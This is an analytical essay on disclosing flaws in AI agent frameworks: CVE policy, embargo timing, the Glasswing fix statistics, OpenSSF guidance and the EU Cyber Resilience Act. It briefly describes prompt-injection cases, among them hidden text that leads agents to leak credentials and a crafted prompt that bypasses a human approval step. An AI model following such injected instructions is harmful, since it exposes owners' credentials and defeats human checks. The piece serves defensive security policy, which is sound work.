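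The best reason to publish a record of an agent flaw is that users can often protect themselves. They can limit who may start the agent, remove tools it doesn't need or replace credentials. A CVE doesn't promise a complete repair. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe CVE's purpose as letting people be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability, which is just as useful when the fix is partial. The same rules forbid numbering authorities from refusing a CVE solely because the technology is AI.

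One objection is that if every agent open to prompt injection had a CVE with no fixed version, scanners would warn about nearly all agents indefinitely, and people would learn to ignore the warnings. This is a good argument against a CVE for prompt injection in general, which the standard catalogue of software weaknesses already lists, in an entry reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*. It is a much weaker argument against a CVE for a specific way strangers can get credentials from one tool.

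A public record could also make users feel safer than they are if it doesn't make clear how narrow a fix is. Anthropic blocked a single command, and Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, though he had not tried a full bypass. If a CVE had listed the next version as fixed, users might have stopped worrying. An August CVE in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that a record can describe a narrow fix accurately. It covers Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for agents. A crafted prompt could get past the step where a person approves code before it runs, and version 0.8.5 fixed this. The record describes only the repair to the approval step, so users have no reason to conclude that the model can now resist manipulation.

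A fix that consists only of documentation is the hardest case. Suppose Anthropic had not blocked the command and had only warned people to use the tool on trusted changes and recommended that a maintainer approve runs for all external contributors. Every version of the program would then be equally affected, so a scanner would flag a company that uses the tool only on its own employees' work, and would keep flagging a project after it had followed the advice.

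Recent guidance gives some support to both sides. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for AI companies that assign CVEs to flaws they find in other organisations' software. Those terms exclude flaws that attackers can reach only in an unsupported setup, so Anthropic's warning would rule out a CVE, because it makes reviewing strangers' changes an unsupported use. But this would be a bad rule if it let developers avoid a CVE by withdrawing support for a dangerous use after somebody reported it. Someone who set up the tool before the warning appeared would have little reason to reread the documentation.

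The pilot also suggests asking whether users could change their configuration, and whether the developer should have left a function out of the default setup. It recommends that records describe the configurations in which a flaw matters. That would help readers, but a scanner that checks only versions would still raise false alarms.

An advisory is easier to justify than a CVE for a documentation-only fix. The developer can use it to explain which setups are at risk, which setting to change and whether to replace credentials, and publishing it takes little effort. OpenClaw published roughly this kind of advisory for the function that let plugins run commands, and one of the remedies was a clearer security policy. A CVE is worth the extra false alarms if the developer's recommended setup exposes users, but much less so if only an unusual configuration does.

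Anthropic went beyond documentation and changed the code, so older copies of the tool lacked a protection that newer ones had. A CVE could have recorded that difference for people who had pinned the tool to a particular version. GitHub controlled the Copilot software, so users had no update to install. An advisory would still have been enough to warn them to replace their credentials and check the tasks they had already given the agent.

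## When to publish a flaw and whom to tell

An advisory about Comment and Control would have prompted users to replace their credentials. But an advisory also informs attackers, and if it is published before a fix exists, it may help attackers more than users. People who find flaws therefore usually accept an embargo. In 2026, several experienced maintainers began to argue that embargoes had stopped protecting users and might even be endangering them.

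### The argument for an embargo

The argument has three premises:

1. Few other people know about the flaw or will find it soon.
2. The developer will fix it before they do.
3. Users will install the fix before attackers can use what the advisory reveals.

If all three hold, keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready protects users better than publishing it immediately. The argument also depends on users being unable to do anything useful in the meantime. Users of ordinary software often can't, but the owner of an agent can sometimes protect herself by changing its settings if she knows about the flaw.

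The first two premises depend on each other. The table shows the probability that someone else has found a flaw by the end of an embargo, assuming the chance is the same every day.

| Chance of discovery per day | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 60% |
| 5% | 30% | 79% | 99% |

Ninety days has long been a common limit for embargoes. An embargo of that length is reasonable for a flaw in the top row but very risky for one in the bottom row. Nobody has measured the daily rate for agent frameworks.

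### Whether anyone else knows

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The kernel's developers now ask anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public because, according to the kernel's *Security bugs*, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. They still ask finders to withhold the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug) and mention only that one exists.

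Other maintainers reached similar conclusions on oss-security, a public mailing list. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams", although they already limited embargoes to 90 days. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model. Tarreau (2026) replied that he increasingly removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, then merges and releases it. In his view, users remain exposed for as long as maintainers wait.

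One correspondent objected that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while publication pressures them and helps attackers. He had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project and heard of no duplicate reports. Bachmeyer (2026) suspected that the message was machine-written advertising because it came from a sales address, and noted that many maintainers no longer answer such reports. The objection about pressure is still sound. Bachmeyer's better answer was that secrecy can itself delay the patch, and that duplicate reports may be a sign that the embargo should end.

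These maintainers see the private reports, so they are well placed to notice duplicates, but they gave no counts. Duplicates also show only that other researchers found the same flaw, though it is reasonable to infer that attackers with the same tools would find it too.

There is less evidence for agent frameworks. Two people probably found the same flaw in how OpenClaw checked a secret token, and many others were searching the same new code. The first premise is therefore weak for easily found flaws in OpenClaw. It is stronger for a framework that nobody else is examining, but the framework's maintainers cannot know whether anyone else is.

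Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that public clues about a flaw add to the danger. Willison (2026) quotes his account of one case, in which developers shared a security patch for discussion. His website was receiving probes for that type of flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy also gave his own AI agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have exploited it well before the public patch.

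The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment. Websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, and a probe is not a successful attack. The experiment doesn't have this problem, but it covered only one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knew the rumour was true. An attacker would also have to follow up false rumours, though an agent could do that with little effort.

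If he is right, the risky period for open-source software begins when the fix appears in public code. This happened with Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that Hyunwoo Kim reported in May. The fix was public while its security implications were under embargo, and the embargo ended when somebody else recognised what the fix was for and said so. The curl project keeps fixes for its more serious flaws private and merges them into the public code no more than 48 hours before a release. Even 48 hours is a long time if attackers need only minutes. At OpenClaw, up to 13 days passed between a fix and its advisory, so anyone watching the code could have learned of a flaw before most owners did.

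### Whether a fix arrives in time

The best public figures on this come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic's public dashboard gives the number of open-source flaws at each stage, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
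| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some reports went to maintainers without an outside review, so not every report passed through every stage. About 12 percent of the reported flaws had a patch.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower figure of 217 fixed flaws, from a critical analysis by VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's ledger of individual findings lists 217 as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement.

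The 12 percent makes fixing look slower than it is, because many of the reports were recent. A fairer test is to look only at the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those, 967 of the flaws (61 percent) still had no known patch more than five months later. A 90-day embargo starting on 22 May would have ended in August.

Some of those 967 may have been duplicates or mistakes that needed no patch. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet judged nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

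VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in November. It concludes that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. VulnCheck had earlier noted one such case, in which AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. But such a sudden rise suggests that Anthropic had begun marking duplicates in bulk, and some of the duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice.

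A shortage of people to review flaws slows both those who report them and those who fix them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers then have to check and fix what they receive. Rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. Its maintainer wrote on Hacker News that about three quarters contained something worth looking at. GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign him a CVE instead of two or three days, so he releases fixes before scanners can recognise the flaws.

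The CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are in established software such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, not in agent frameworks. The evidence on fixes in frameworks is mixed. OpenClaw fixed some of Christopher Lusk's findings within hours, but about half of the AI flaws in huntr's data remained unfixed after disclosure. Some maintainers may never have seen the reports that huntr left unprocessed.

AI may speed up repairs, but a hurried patch can be incomplete. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to patch six complex flaws. The models rarely removed every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the software behaved. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and newer models may do better.

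The second premise, that a fix is coming, doesn't hold at all for prompt injection that crosses no trust boundary. If the maintainers don't intend to change anything, an embargo only keeps owners from protecting themselves.

### Whether users install the fix

The time between disclosure and reported attacks differed widely for flaws in Langflow and Flowise, the two visual builders. Both flaws could let an attacker run code on the server. According to the security company Sysdig, attackers exploited Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 within about 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026. Sysdig knew of no public demonstration at the time, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory. Flowise's CVE-2025-59528 became public in September 2025, when a fixed version was available, but VulnCheck did not report attacks until April 2026.

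Someone who updated once a week would have been safe from the Flowise attacks but might have been too late for Langflow. A longer embargo would not have helped in either case. For Langflow, it would only have delayed the same race between attackers and users installing the fix. The Flowise users still exposed in April had already had months to install theirs. These are the dates when somebody first noticed an attack, and earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

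Automatic updates would help much more than changing the publication date, at least for people who run an agent at home. Companies are often reluctant to use them because an update can be malicious or break other software. These companies gain the most from a private warning a few days before publication, provided that the flaw stays secret until then.

### Four policies

Finders and maintainers can choose among four broad policies.

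| Policy | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay, such as 90 days | Maintainers with little time | Users, if an attacker finds the flaw first |
| Short delay, from a week to 45 days | Users of projects that respond quickly | Volunteers, and users of slower projects |
| Immediate publication with a fix | Users who update at once | Users who must test updates first |
| Early notice without details | Owners who can protect themselves | Users of small projects, if the notice gives the flaw away |

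For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 for others. The target is seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic may add two weeks if a maintainer is making progress, and it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

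A recent case in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, shows how a short limit might work. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the security company Wiz reported serious flaws on 24 August 2026. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October. A 30-day limit would have expired on 23 September, two days after they began work on a fix. Even with a two-week extension, the flaws would have become public two weeks before the patches. But the developers might have started sooner with an earlier deadline, and because of a leak, attack code was circulating the night before the release anyway (Willison, 2026).

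Linux kernel developers also use a short delay, but it starts when a fix is ready. They may hold back the fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare to install it. This puts no pressure on whoever writes the fix and sets no limit on how long users may wait for one.

Publishing as soon as a fix is ready works best if the notice is clear. Tarreau's habit of leaving out details might slow attackers a little, but they can use a model to read the changed code. Ordinary users rely on the description, and if the advisory leaves out the details too, they can't judge how urgently they should update.

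Early notice can take several forms. Since 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Anthropic's ledger reveals much less before a deadline. At first it shows only a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding. Once Anthropic publishes the finding, anyone can check that it matches the hash, but until then users can't act on the entry.

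Naming the flawed product helps attackers more when the product is small. An attacker who learns that an operating system has a flaw still has an enormous amount of code to search, but an AI tool could quickly search all of a small agent framework. Advice such as "turn off the phone extension until the next release" is more useful to owners, but it also narrows the attacker's search further. Giving such advice makes sense if many owners would follow it, or if attackers already know about the flaw.

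For most flaws in popular agent frameworks, publishing the flaw at the same time as its fix looks like the best of the four options. The code is public, many people are searching it, and the fix can help them find the flaw. A short delay is more defensible when several projects have to release fixes together.

### Flaws that many frameworks share

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), of IBM Research, argue that many flaws in AI agents belong to classes familiar from older software. Developers of different frameworks can therefore make the same mistake independently. Check Point's researchers, for instance, found 11 flaws in six frameworks.

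If the mistake is in a library that all the frameworks use, the finder should tell the library's maintainers first, because one fix there may protect everyone. If each framework has its own faulty code, the finder needs to tell all the developers, preferably at the same time. Otherwise, anyone who reads the first advisory has a clue to the flaws in the other frameworks. Anthropic's policy for flaws that recur across projects is to notify the affected projects and give every maintainer the information they need before publication.

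Each additional recipient can leak the flaw or ask for more time. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, argues that a flaw in the Linux kernel affects so many suppliers that a fully coordinated release is impossible. Coordinating six frameworks is more manageable, but thousands of companies may have built products on them. The finder can tell the frameworks' developers privately and leave those companies to learn from the advisories. This is unfair to the companies' customers, but it makes the flaw much easier to keep secret.

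Somebody also has to set the publication date and settle disagreements. A researcher who is telling only two or three recipients can do this alone. For larger groups, an independent coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is a better choice, because it has no product to promote and already has contacts at many companies. However, its staff may not know the small projects and, like everyone else, have a large number of reports to handle.

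When a weakness is in the model rather than in a framework's code, both the company that trained the model and the frameworks' developers need to know. The company can make the model harder to manipulate, and the developers can restrict what a manipulated model may do. If no framework has faulty code to repair and the same advice applies to all of them, a general warning is better than a separate advisory for each, which would give users dozens of notices with no fixed version to install.

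No developer has to respond to a general warning, and a scanner cannot match it to the software on a machine. So if a specific protection in one framework fails, that framework's users need an advisory as well. In Comment and Control, a general warning could have explained the pattern, and separate advisories could have listed what each tool's users should change.

### A system for reporting AI flaws

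Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) try to solve some of these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They address flaws in general-purpose AI systems, including harmful behaviour that is not a security vulnerability, and make three main proposals. Finders should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. AI companies should run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A coordination centre should pass each report on to every company whose systems may have the same flaw.

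The third proposal would help most with agents. A finder who shows that hidden text can control one model often cannot tell which other models or frameworks have the same problem, and may have no contacts at the companies behind them. A form that records the model, the settings and how often the attack worked would also save maintainers from having to ask for some of those details.

But the proposals date from March 2025, before AI-written reports began arriving in large numbers. A language model can fill in a form as easily as it writes a report, and a broad definition of a flaw would give volunteers even more to read. Without enough staff to reject bad reports, the coordination centre would only distribute them more widely. Its records of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers. These are good reasons to start with large companies, which can pay for staff, rather than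 with projects run by volunteers.

The proposal for legal protection matters less to someone who studies an open-source framework on their own computer, because they don't need anyone's permission to attack it. The legal risk is greater when the research involves a hosted service or someone else's agent. A company's terms of use may forbid the test, and computer-crime laws may apply if the researcher isn't authorised. Some researchers might therefore avoid the work or publish anonymously without telling the company first.

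A company can reduce researchers' legal risk by promising not to sue those who follow its rules. In the United States, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring charges over good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop private lawsuits or bind prosecutors in other countries, and a company cannot give permission on behalf of a customer whose email the researcher reads.

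The main objection is that an attacker who is caught could claim to be a researcher. Clear rules reduce this problem, for example by requiring researchers to use test accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw, and delete any private data. Such rules are harder to follow when testing agents, because a researcher who plants instructions on a web page for one agent cannot be sure that a stranger's agent won't read them too.

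### The OpenSSF's guidance

In May 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published advice for finders and maintainers in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026). Aniszczyk and colleagues ask finders to send a private demonstration of the flaw, a proposed patch and tests that would catch the same mistake if it returned. They also ask finders to say how they used AI and to expect that someone else may have found the flaw already. They advise maintainers to publish a threat model they can cite when they reject a report.

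Much of this suits agent frameworks. OpenClaw's maintainers already ask for proposed fixes, and their security policy does what Aniszczyk and colleagues want a threat model to do. A demonstration is especially useful for an agent because the maintainer can see whether the attack got past a protection or only manipulated the model.

The advice on patches is more debatable. Aniszczyk and colleagues write, "Fixes are more important than findings. Full stop," and estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a report. A good patch can save much of that time, but the maintainer still has to check it. If a model wrote the patch, the results of Mierczuk and colleagues suggest that it may well be incomplete.

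The guidance from Aniszczyk and colleagues recommends a private channel, whereas the kernel's developers want AI-found bugs discussed in public. Both want the demonstration kept private until users can install a fix. Madhavapeddy's experiment raises doubt about how much this protects anyone once the general nature of the flaw is known, though it does avoid giving a finished attack to people who could not have built one.

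### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Most of these rules are voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes legal duties on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to follow a timetable:

- within 24 hours, send an early warning to the authorities
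- within 72 hours, send a fuller notification
- within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, send a final report.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Severe security incidents must be reported on a similar timetable. A private report of a flaw does not trigger the deadlines unless there is evidence of exploitation, so the Act would not have required notice of most of the flaws that outside researchers have reported in OpenClaw.

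Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft of the Act in a 2023 open letter. They feared that governments might use unfixed flaws for spying or that attackers might steal the reports. The final Act partly limits this danger because the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. It also lets the authorities delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. A single collection of unfixed, exploited flaws is still an attractive target. The 24-hour limit is short for a small company, although attackers began exploiting the Langflow flaw sooner than that.

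Unpaid open-source developers are mostly outside the Act. It does not apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it places no duties on individuals who only contribute code to someone else's project. Foundations and similar organisations may count as "open-source software stewards" if they give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards' duties are lighter and include keeping a security policy, cooperating with the authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, reporting exploited flaws. They cannot be fined under the Act. OpenClaw's foundation looks like a steward, while a company that sells an OpenClaw-based product in the EU would have the full duties of a manufacturer.

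The Act will still affect volunteers, because companies with legal deadlines depend on their code. Aniszczyk and colleagues expect more companies to create forks, their own versions of a project, if the maintainers can't fix flaws quickly enough. A fork could protect the company's customers while leaving everyone else with the flawed original. From December 2027, the Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix. A shared fix could save a volunteer from having to write one.
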